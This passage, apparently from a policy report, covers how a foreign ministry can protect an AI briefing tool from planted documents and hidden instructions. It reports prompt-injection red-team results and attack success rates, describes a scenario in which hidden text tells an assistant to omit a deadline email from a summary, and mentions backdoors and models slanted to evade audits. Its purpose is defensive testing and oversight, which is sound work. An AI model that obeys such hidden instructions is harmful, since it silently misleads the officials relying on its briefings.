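The officer should also avoid typing the line into the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised chatbot or conventional resources. Doctors who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two chatbot groups was not significant overall, although doctors who saw the chatbot's analysis first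 did better on final diagnoses and next steps. Doctors who gave their own analysis first typed it into the chatbot, which was then meant to produce an independent list. In a sample of those cases, the chatbot's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot went first. An officer who types "likely staying" into the tool may get the same opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

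Measures that force people to think do not always counter biased AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

### Opening the passages behind the key claims

Next, the officer opens the tool's draft and checks the two or three claims that the conclusion depends on. The ministry's software could hold the item until the officer has opened the source passage for each one.

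The tool's own explanation is a poor substitute for the passage. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants who had explanations did worst when the tool's suggestions were wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered before seeing a model's output, after seeing it, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the output was misleading, their second answers were often no better than their first, or worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. A manipulated tool can also produce a fluent argument for whatever the attacker wants.

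*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Sources seem more useful. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can make people rely more on a chatbot, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers. Both findings support linking each claim in the draft to the exact source passage.

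*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) says that for such checking to work, a tool must cite its documents, mark exact quotations and keep facts apart from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team reports that a driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report that before it calls the driving "evasive". In the border item, "engineers have poured concrete" is a fact the officer can check in the attaché's cable, while "routine activity" is a description, so the officer should ask what evidence supports it.

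The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A tool that writes "three reports mention tents and one mentions foundations" would leave the officer more room to judge than one that writes "treat as an exercise".

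### Looking for evidence against the conclusion

Checking the cited passages cannot reveal a cable that the draft never cites. The officer therefore asks what the ministry would expect to see if the conclusion were wrong. If the troops meant to stay, there might be permanent foundations, winter fuel or leases on local houses. The officer then searches the cables for those words without using the tool, because an attacker could have manipulated it to produce a weak opposing case.

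ICD 203 already requires something close to this. Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement. There is less experimental support for this than for committing first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier work in which making users consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance. It gives no figures, and says users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. An officer who has to fill in an "evidence against" box every morning will soon start copying the previous day's answer, so the ministry should reserve the step for items where it matters.

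### A second reader who does not use the tool

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of manipulated briefings. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16%

If both rely on the same tool, the second may miss exactly what the first missed, and the figure stays at 40%. Most real pairs fall in between. With r as the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

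both miss = 0.40² + r × 0.40 × 0.60

If one reviewer catches 60 of 100 manipulated briefings, two reviewers whose misses are independent would together catch 84. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, they would catch 72.

Seniority does not make up for a shared source of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If two very experienced readers saw the same wrong suggestion and their errors were otherwise independent, both would be wrong about 30% of the time (0.545²), compared with 64% for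 two inexperienced readers.

The second reader on the border item should therefore see neither the draft nor the officer's note. This person is given only the question "What is the army doing at the crossing?", searches the cables and writes a one-line answer. The head of department compares the two readers' lines. Both readers use the ministry's archive, so a forged cable could fool them both. A phone call to the attaché would be a better check on a claim that rests on a single document.

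Some people propose using several AI models to provide this independence. Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University recommends it in the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, alongside human judgement, to stop analysts converging on the same conclusions. Three models that each fail 40% of the time would all fail only 6.4% of the time if their errors were independent. Models from different developers are less likely to share a backdoor, but five planted articles will affect every model that reads them. Three matching answers would then make the false withdrawal look better confirmed than one model's answer did.

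A second model would have to search a different collection to provide an independent check on the documents. It should also receive no hint of anyone else's conclusion. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested whether four models changed yes-or-no answers when told what friends, experts or other models had answered, and its subtitle reports that human experts mattered more than other models. A note saying that the attaché agrees could lead the second model to repeat that conclusion.

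### Labelling what the tool wrote

The people who received the false report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that it came from a chatbot. A label on the border item could prevent the same problem: "An AI tool found the sources and drafted the first paragraph. The desk officer wrote the estimate. A second reader reached the same view from the cables alone." The label has to survive editing, so the head of department should not be able to delete it to save space.

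The US standard for open-source material already covers how analysts document their use of AI. A Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) bill has a section on clearly labelling AI outputs in targeting work, but that section would not cover a diplomatic briefing.

A label's wording probably affects whether it helps. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found, in medical decision experiments, that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, and that stressing its risk of error helped more than stressing its accuracy. The minister would learn almost nothing from "AI-assisted" printed on every page, but "Nobody has checked this item without the tool" gives the minister a reason to ask a question.

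### What training adds

Only one of these experiments used working intelligence analysts, and it tested them on images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts to judge whether images were real or AI-generated. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk about telltale flaws, such as plastic-looking skin and floating chairs, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts started with one set of images and half with the other, so the researchers could compare accuracy on the same images before and after training.

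The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because analysts became better at recognising real photographs. Its own regression table supports a smaller and different effect. The 9 points come from a term that, in this design, reflects which set of images was easier. Comparing like with like gives these figures:

| Images | Set A, before and after | Set B, before and after | Average gain |
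|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72%, 78% | 68%, 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67%, 71% | 61%, 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78%, 87% | 77%, 84% | 8 points |

On this reading, half an hour of training helped modestly, mostly with spotting fakes. The paper's separate analysis of how well analysts told the two kinds apart fits these figures better than it fits the headline. The study did not test whether the improvement lasted.

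Even a large gain in spotting generated photographs would be weak evidence that people can catch manipulated text. A generated photograph can contain visible signs of its origin, such as a hand with six fingers, but a false sentence about soldiers leaving has no such flaw. Recognizing that AI wrote the sentence wouldn't help either, because the ministry's own tool also writes honest drafts. The officer has to check whether the sources support the sentence, which is a different skill from recognizing generated content.

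Closer evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared two groups of trained doctors, one given error-free chatbot recommendations and the other given some wrong ones. The error-free group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The trial shows that trained people still follow bad advice, but not that training is useless, since it had no untrained group for comparison. Teaching people about their own biases has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which it reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors and another in which it did nothing for medical students.

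The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study did better than the public, but the study could not show that training was the reason. A ministry that trains its officers should use examples. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which written checklists of visual clues, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. For briefings, that suggests giving officers old drafts with errors inserted, then showing them the passage that would have exposed each error.

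### Pfaff's recommendations and the US standards

Using several models is one of five recommendations in Pfaff's article, which argues that generative AI now takes part in analysts' reasoning and that existing standards do not cover this. ICD 203 never mentions AI, but it already contains more of what she wants than that suggests:

| Pfaff recommends | ICD 203 requires |
|---|---|
| Marking what the AI contributed and describing the prompts | Describing sources and methods, and separating information from assumptions and judgements |
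| Protecting dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques | Analysing alternatives, and telling readers about significant disagreements between agencies |
| Using several AI models together with human judgement | Considering alternative perspectives and contrary information |
| Training analysts in AI's limits and in criticising its output | Annual training, but on the analytic standards |
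| Audit logs, validation steps and reviews of AI-related mistakes | Regular evaluation of finished products, and an ombuds for complaints about bias |

The largest gaps are in the first and last rows. An evaluator who sees only a finished product cannot tell that a tool dropped the attaché's cable, but the prompts, retrieved passages and original draft would reveal it. ODNI's AI directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, does not fill the gap because it refers questions of analytic bias back to ICD 203. McMahon argues for updating ICD 203 and keeping the human analyst responsible for every assessment. That is sensible provided the analyst also gets the time and access to check, since otherwise the rule only determines who is blamed.

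The older directive is stricter in that it forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The tool's original draft, "probably a seasonal engineering exercise, with medium confidence", breaks that rule.

### Which items deserve the full procedure

Committing first costs little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues it added about a minute to a case of ten or eleven minutes, and that difference was not significant. A ministry can ask for a recorded judgement, a look at the key passages and a label on every item. The search for contrary evidence and the second reader cost more, perhaps 45 minutes of staff time between them. If they cut the share of missed manipulations from 40% to 16%, the price of each extra catch is:

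hours per extra catch = 0.75 ÷ (share of items manipulated × 0.24)

If one item in 1,000 is manipulated, that comes to 3,125 hours, more than any private office would spend. Among items that an adversary has a strong reason to target, the share might be one in 50, which reduces the time to about 156 hours, or a month of one officer's work. Both shares are guesses, but the time required depends on them so heavily that a ministry should concentrate its effort on the few subjects adversaries have most reason to target. The second reader can work at the same time as the officer, so the briefing might be only fifteen minutes later.

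An item should get the full procedure if the decision would be hard to reverse and somebody outside the ministry would gain from a particular answer. Examples include military movements before a negotiation, sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and any use of force. A summary of freight volumes doesn't qualify unless the minister is about to sign a contract with a haulage firm. Items that rest on a single source or on barely reported events should get higher priority.

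Urgent items are the hardest to review, because an attacker can plant a story at four in the morning to leave little time for checks before the briefing goes out at seven. If the second reader cannot finish checking an item, it should go to the minister labelled as not fully checked, and the minister can choose a step that is easy to undo, such as postponing one session of the talks.

The ministry should draw up the list by subject, in advance. If staff decide each morning how closely to check the draft based on how alarming it looks, the neighbour's intelligence service will get the light check it wants, because it is trying to make the item look routine.

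## Testing the tool and watching it in use

Full human review is practical for only a few briefing items a day. For the rest, the ministry depends on the tool's resistance to manipulation, which it can measure only by staging attacks on the tool.

### Testing the whole tool

Suppliers usually publish test results for a model, but a briefing also depends on search, connectors, filters and reviewers. The model that answers may also differ from the one the customer expects. When a safety classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5.1 as a possible cyber risk, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In a coding test that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

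The same arrangement seems to have weakened another product. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 5 without the classifier, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded. In September, with the classifier on, 2.68% succeeded, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. A safeguard against misuse by users probably made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed this.

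The ministry should therefore attack a full copy of the tool, with the same system prompt, search, filters and settings, and a copy of the document collection. Testers put the hostile document where a real attacker could, such as the public inbox, and leave the search to find it. Suppose the search retrieves the document half the time and the document changes the conclusion in 40% of the drafts that include it. Suppose also that 60% of the changed conclusions survive review, and that half of those change the minister's decision:

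0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%

These rates are invented, but they show why testers should record each stage. If the testers had pasted the document straight into the model, they would have measured 40%. Halving any one of the four rates halves the final figure, so the ministry can start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

### Access, goal, budget and success

Before the test, the ministry writes down what the attacker can do and what would count as success, so that nobody can adjust the terms to suit the result. For the border briefing, the terms might be:

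| Term | Border briefing |
|---|---|
| Access | Can publish web pages and email the ministry; has an ordinary subscription to the same model; never sees the briefing |
| Goal | The minister goes ahead with Thursday's talks, believing that the troops are about to leave |
| Budget | Two people, two weeks and 100 documents |
| Success | Readers choose to go ahead more often when the hostile document is in the collection |

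A second round should give the attacker an insider's access, including the system prompt and the finished drafts, so that the results still apply if those details leak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gave attackers similarly generous access. Because participants saw the whole conversation that preceded their hostile text and knew which action they had to trigger, the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

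Success is easy to define when the attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending an email, because software can check whether it did. Software made this kind of check in 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, and the other two depended entirely on the wording of the answer. An altered judgement leaves no such trace, so testers need a clean briefing for comparison.

### The paired briefing test

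In a paired test, the tool writes a briefing twice, once with the hostile document and once without it. Readers who do not know which version is which then record the decision each one supports.

The testers choose past items whose outcome is now known. For each item, they prepare two versions of the document collection, one with a hostile document and one clean. If the hostile document contains a hidden instruction, the clean version keeps the document but removes the instruction. If the hostile document is a planted source, the clean version leaves it out, and the search returns the next-best match instead. The question, prompt, settings and model version stay the same. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the tool writes several drafts from each version, and software picks one at random for each reader.

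The readers should be officers who use such briefings but did not help design the test. Each reads only one version of an item, since anyone who saw both would notice the difference. For the border item, they choose between going ahead with the talks, going ahead but bringing up the concrete foundations, and postponing. They also estimate the chance that the troops will leave within a week, which can reveal a shift in judgment too small to change the decision.

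Suppose 20 readers each judge 40 items, half of them manipulated. That gives 400 readings of each kind and takes each reader about 80 minutes, at two minutes an item. If readers choose the attacker's preferred decision in 88 of the clean readings and 148 of the manipulated ones, the effect is:

148/400 − 88/400 = 37% − 22% = 15 percentage points

Without the clean readings, the testers would have attributed all 37% to the attack. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 to 21 points. The real uncertainty is greater because people who read the same item tend to react alike. Adding items therefore reduces it more than adding readers.

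An average shift of 15 points could mean that every item moved slightly or that six of the 40 reversed completely, so the testers should also list the results by item. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends the same breakdown for attacks on agents. A low success rate for stealing a user's files may matter more than a high success rate for sending a harmless email.

The clean briefings also show whether a tool resists manipulation only because it does very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American open-weight model developer Reflection, reports that attacks on the model Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded in only 1.2% of episodes in one test, but that without any attack the model completed just 61% of its tasks in that test and 22% in a second. A briefing tool that called every deployment "unclear" would be just as hard to manipulate, but useless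 to the minister. The ministry should count how often clean briefings lead readers to the right decision, and reject a defence that lowers this figure too far.

Finally, the testers can repeat the exercise with drafts that have gone through the desk officer's normal checks. The difference between the two results shows how much those checks contribute.

### How government and outside red teams test

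Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission. Their published tests mostly cover hijacking, in which a hostile document makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The teams usually report an attack success rate.

This rate depends heavily on how hard the attackers tried. In January 2025, CAISI published the results of an exercise with the UK AI Security Institute on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. The two institutes then wrote attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from a simulated workplace, and scored them on tasks they had set aside. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings, which suggests that attackers don't need to know the target in detail. A ministry could copy this method by having its red team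 develop attacks on last spring's border items and scoring them on the autumn items.

A fixed list of known attacks can still mislead a buyer. The security firm Gray Swan has an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks by trial and error. An older version of Shade had a 2.68% success rate against Opus 5 in September. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Shade had trained on the same scenarios used to score it. The higher rate therefore doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed in practice, but it shows that they can succeed far more often than the earlier test suggested. Detectors that inspect what the model reads cut the new rate to 18.21%, though Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

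Public competitions recruit many human attackers. In the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Most scenarios required them to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the assistant complies, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline. This resembles a briefing that omits the attaché's cable. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

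The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed the second time, even on the model they had first worked on, so a ministry should not clear a suspicious document after one harmless run. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. A ministry's red team should therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models. The ministry should also expect a document that works on its main model to work on its second supplier's model too.

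CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that red-teaming contests help keep tests current, because real attackers keep inventing techniques and tailoring them to their targets. Gray Swan now runs such contests regularly. In October, Fortune's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a new series for AI agents offered $300,000 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. That contest covered misuse in general, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how often a planted document would slant a briefing.

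Newer models do much better against attacks collected from earlier contests. In September, the attacks' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, it was 9.2% within 15 attempts, and against most others it was between 24% and 53%. A ministry could reasonably use these figures to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to approve a finished tool.

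Scores from one setting are a poor guide to results in another. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in a restricted coding test but often failed when it operated a computer. Reflection ran AgentDojo's tasks in its own software, which cut each document to 2,000 characters, and warns that its scores are not comparable with published ones. That cut would remove an instruction on page 31 of an annex, but the ministry's tool might read the whole annex. Test runs can also be mislabeled. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs marked "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning mode because a default setting had changed. Testers should record the settings the tool actually used.

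### What the numbers can support

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts on the border briefing and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would produce this result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. A true rate of 1% would still be dangerous, because an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability:

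1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Published tests that report both single and repeated attempts show how far this calculation can be from the observed result:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
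| Opus 4.6, operating a computer (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, July 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

In all four tests, the calculation overstates the attacker's chance of success. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so successes cluster in the easy ones and many further attempts on the hard ones fail. In the last row, the attacker would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios if the attempts had been independent, but it broke 13.

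The calculation can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first. A real attacker learns from failures or gets a better method, as the new version of Shade did.

When a test finds no successful attacks, treating repeated attempts as independent makes the tool look safer than the evidence justifies. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.27%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 110 independent results and the limit would be about 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had developed against an older model.

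For its 300 attempts, the ministry's red team should therefore use many different documents and questions, not ten rewordings of the same 30. It should report the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of items on which any attempt succeeded. Reflection explains that the first figure measures how often an attack works and the second measures whether a determined attacker can find a way in.

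### What to log

A test covers the tool only as it was that day, and only the attacks that the testers tried. The ministry therefore needs records from daily use that let it reconstruct any briefing:

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Question, user and time | Finding who asked and why |
| System prompt, settings and saved memory notes | Checking whether someone changed the instructions |
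| Exact model version that answered | Spotting a fallback model or an unannounced update |
| A copy of every retrieved passage, with its rank | Finding every draft that a hostile document reached |
| Filter alerts and what staff did about them | Separating missed attacks from ignored warnings |
| Draft, edits and final text | Tracing where a false sentence entered and who checked it |
| Everyone who received the briefing | Knowing whom to warn |

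The distribution list is easy to overlook because briefings leave the tool by email or on paper. A private secretary may also forward a single item to another ministry, so the office needs a simple way to record such forwarding.

The log is a valuable target because it contains secret cables, the minister's questions and details of the weak points in the tool's defences. The ministry should store it on a separate system and restrict who can read it. It should also prevent the tool's administrators from altering or deleting entries, because an insider who edits the system prompt could otherwise erase the evidence.

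### Test documents, reference questions and drift

Defences can stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a software update disconnects a filter. Staff can check for this by regularly inserting test documents that imitate attacks. One test might be a document with a hidden instruction to add a harmless code word to the draft. Another might be five articles that all trace back to the same invented witness.

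The test documents, which instruct the tool to include a code word in its draft, should concern an invented crossing so that no real question retrieves them. A test account should ask about that crossing every week. If the filter misses the instruction, the code word appears in a draft that no official will read. The wording of the instruction should change often, or the supplier may end up with a filter that recognises only the wording used in the test. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often the filter works. If it catches 18 of 20 test documents, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

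The ministry already keeps forty past questions, with their documents, to rerun after the supplier announces a change. Running some of them every week would help reveal unannounced changes. Versions of a model can differ sharply in how well they resist attack. In one of Reflection's tests, the same fixed attack succeeded 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash and never against its successor, V4.1 Flash. A later update could also make a model more vulnerable. Running the same questions on a second developer's model gives the ministry another comparison, and if the two models' answers start to differ on only one subject, the difference deserves attention.

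Slow drift is harder to see because each day's briefing looks much like the previous one. Staff should compare recent items with those from a fixed period before the dispute became tense, not with last week's items. Suppose 30% of the border items in that period were reassuring, and 12 of the latest 20 are. If the items were independent and nothing had changed, a result at least that high would occur about 0.5% of the time. But a ministry that checks 50 subjects this way would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. False alarms will be more common than this because consecutive items about the same troops are not independent.

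The weekly reference questions help to explain an alarm. If their answers have also become more reassuring, the cause is probably in the model, prompt or software, because the documents behind them have not changed. If their answers are stable, the live documents have probably changed, and the desk officer has to find out whether the troops are really preparing to leave or someone has been planting stories. Useful clues include websites that first appeared that month and a growing share of passages from outside the government. Stable answers do not rule out a problem in the model, because a backdoor that responds only to new events could leave the reference answers unchanged.

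### A hostile document found after three weeks

Suppose a clerk runs a new check three weeks after the freight association's position paper arrived, comparing the visible pages of attachments with their stored text. The check finds that the paper, which has been in the collection since it arrived, contains the hidden instruction to describe the deployment as routine.

The technical staff first save a copy of the paper and the logs, then remove the paper from the files the tool searches. They look for other files from the same sender, or with similar hidden text, because an attacker who sent one document may have sent several. Until they finish, the tool stays off for questions about the border and any other subject the sender wrote about.

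**Finding the affected briefings.** The tool has written 900 drafts in the three weeks, and according to the log, the paper was in the context for 34 of them. Staff recreate each of the 34 ten times with the paper and ten times without it, for 680 runs in all, keeping the model version and the other passages the same. The conclusion clearly changes in nine cases, and another five are too close to call, so staff treat all 14 as affected. The ministry files its briefings in the archive that the tool searches, so staff also look for later drafts that drew on any of the 14. They find four more, for a total of 18.

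Without a record of retrieved passages, staff would have had to treat all 900 drafts as suspect. If the supplier had already withdrawn the old model version, officers would have had to reread the 34 drafts by hand.

**Telling the readers.** The head of department phones the minister the same morning and contacts everyone else who received one of the 18 briefings, including officials in other ministries. A notice that merely mentions "a possible data quality issue" would be easy to ignore. It should identify the false line and give a replacement:

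"In our border item of the 4th, we said the troops would probably leave that week. An outsider planted a document that influenced this statement. Without that document, the evidence suggested they were staying. Please tell us by noon which decisions relied on this item."

The notice should also list the border items that staff have checked and found reliable. Otherwise officials may start to reject accurate warnings too, which would suit some attackers.

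**Revisiting decisions.** The official who took each decision reads the clean draft, which shows what the briefing would have concluded that day, and considers whether they would have decided differently. Using that draft reduces the influence of hindsight. The results might be:

| Decision | Reliance on the false line | Action now |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Thursday's talks as planned | Strong | Raise the foundations at the next round |
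| Cancel an order for satellite images | Strong | Place the order again today |
| Reopen the crossing to lorries | Partial | Suspend until the attaché reports |
| Replace the consul in the border town | None | No change |

Decisions the ministry can still reverse come first, even if others did more harm. The technical staff can explain how the paper changed a draft, but only the responsible officials can judge whether the talks should have gone ahead.

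**Working without the tool.** For the next few days, officers write the affected items from the cables, using ordinary keyword search. If officers have to write all eight items on the page by hand and each takes 45 minutes, the briefing takes six hours of work. Two officers who start at four can finish by seven, or one officer can write the four most important items in that time. The minister should agree in advance which subjects to drop.

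This plan will work only if staff can still prepare the briefing without the tool. Doing so one morning a month would keep them in practice and produce an independent version to compare with the tool's draft.

Staff should use the tool on the border item again only after they have closed the route the paper used and a new paired test has given an acceptable result. The test should include the freight paper, several reworded versions of it and other kinds of attack, because a filter that recognises only this paper would not stop a different attack. Someone outside both the supplier and the team that runs the tool should approve its return, since both have reasons to want it back quickly.

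## What governments require before and during deployment

Governments wrote most of their binding AI rules for decisions about the public, such as who receives a benefit or a visa. Many of these rules exempt tools that advise senior officials on foreign and military affairs, or define AI decisions too narrowly to cover them. A foreign ministry can therefore comply with every rule that applies to it and still not know whether an outsider could manipulate its border briefing.

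### US rules for civilian agencies

American federal agencies must follow memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). One of these, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

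Before deploying such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects and the quality of the data behind it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool for changes, train its operators and provide human oversight. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

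It is unclear whether the border briefing would count as high-impact in an American department. Human review does not take a tool out of the category, but the department could argue that the tool's draft is only one of several things the minister relies on. M-25-21 also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include sanctions enforcement, attacks that could injure people, and translation in an interaction that directly informs a decision. Assessments of another country's intentions are not on the list, so a tool that assesses whether an army is leaving could face fewer checks than one that translates a visa interview.

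The memorandum lists deliberate manipulation as a source of risk, but none of its minimum practices requires anyone to attack the tool. An agency could satisfy the testing rule with ordinary questions and honest documents. If it has no access to the model, it may test it by asking questions and observing the answers, even though Lamerton and Roger found that models trained to favour a particular person mostly passed audits from the outside. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

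A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), comes closer to protecting the advice itself. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements that users cannot see. Agencies must write these principles into new contracts. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter about its contracts, describes them as principles that agencies must enforce.

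A slant towards Varden, the invented engineering firm, would breach the duty to be truthful even though it would not be partisan, but the agency would have to discover it. M-26-04 requires vendors to supply only an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, any changes a reseller made to the model's output, and features that trace answers to their sources. For the border briefing, these optional items are much more useful than the compulsory ones. M-26-04 also discourages agencies from demanding model weights, which most scans for backdoors need.

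An agency can end its contract with a vendor that refuses to correct a breach, but the agency must first decide that a breach has occurred. According to Wilkinson, the civic groups that want Grok suspended argued in February 2026 that its failures are incompatible with the government's own purchasing requirements. Several agencies still use it. For later changes, Vought refers agencies to OMB's general purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, under which agencies should consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when adding AI features or components. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

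### Protecting data without protecting advice

Security standards usually aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Integrity here means that nobody has altered the information without permission. The freight association's paper would not violate integrity, even though its hidden instruction changes the briefing, because the paper arrives through the public inbox exactly as its author wrote it and does not alter any cables.

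FedRAMP is the US government's security approval programme for cloud services. Assessors check a provider's access controls, encryption, logging, backups and similar measures against a catalogue of controls from NIST, and agencies can reuse the result. The High level is for information whose loss, alteration or unavailability could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Wilkinson reports that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's bid for High authorisation. Authorisation would be good evidence that xAI can protect government data, but it would reveal little about whether Grok slants its answers or follows malicious instructions in a document.

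The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees how US agencies handle classified information. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that staff may not enter classified or controlled information into an AI system connected to the internet or to other infrastructure outside the agency's control. This would keep the attaché's cable out of a consumer chatbot. The notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside material such as web pages but do not pass on what users type. ISOO says these systems are common in regulated settings because they better protect users' data. However, they still take in outside material, which is the only route an attacker needs to change the minister's briefing.

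The intelligence provisions of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 direct the National Security Agency to develop an AI security playbook, mainly to stop foreign states from stealing advanced AI technology. But a supplier could prevent all such theft and still sell a tool that planted articles can mislead.

### National security systems and company audits

OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-26-04 exclude national security systems, which US law defines as those that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. M-26-04 still encourages agencies to apply its principles to these systems where practicable. M-25-21 also exempts intelligence agencies' other systems from its practices for high-impact AI. It refers agencies to separate policies, such as the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles.

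The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, according to Schuler, but they did not prevent the false report on the Chinese ship.

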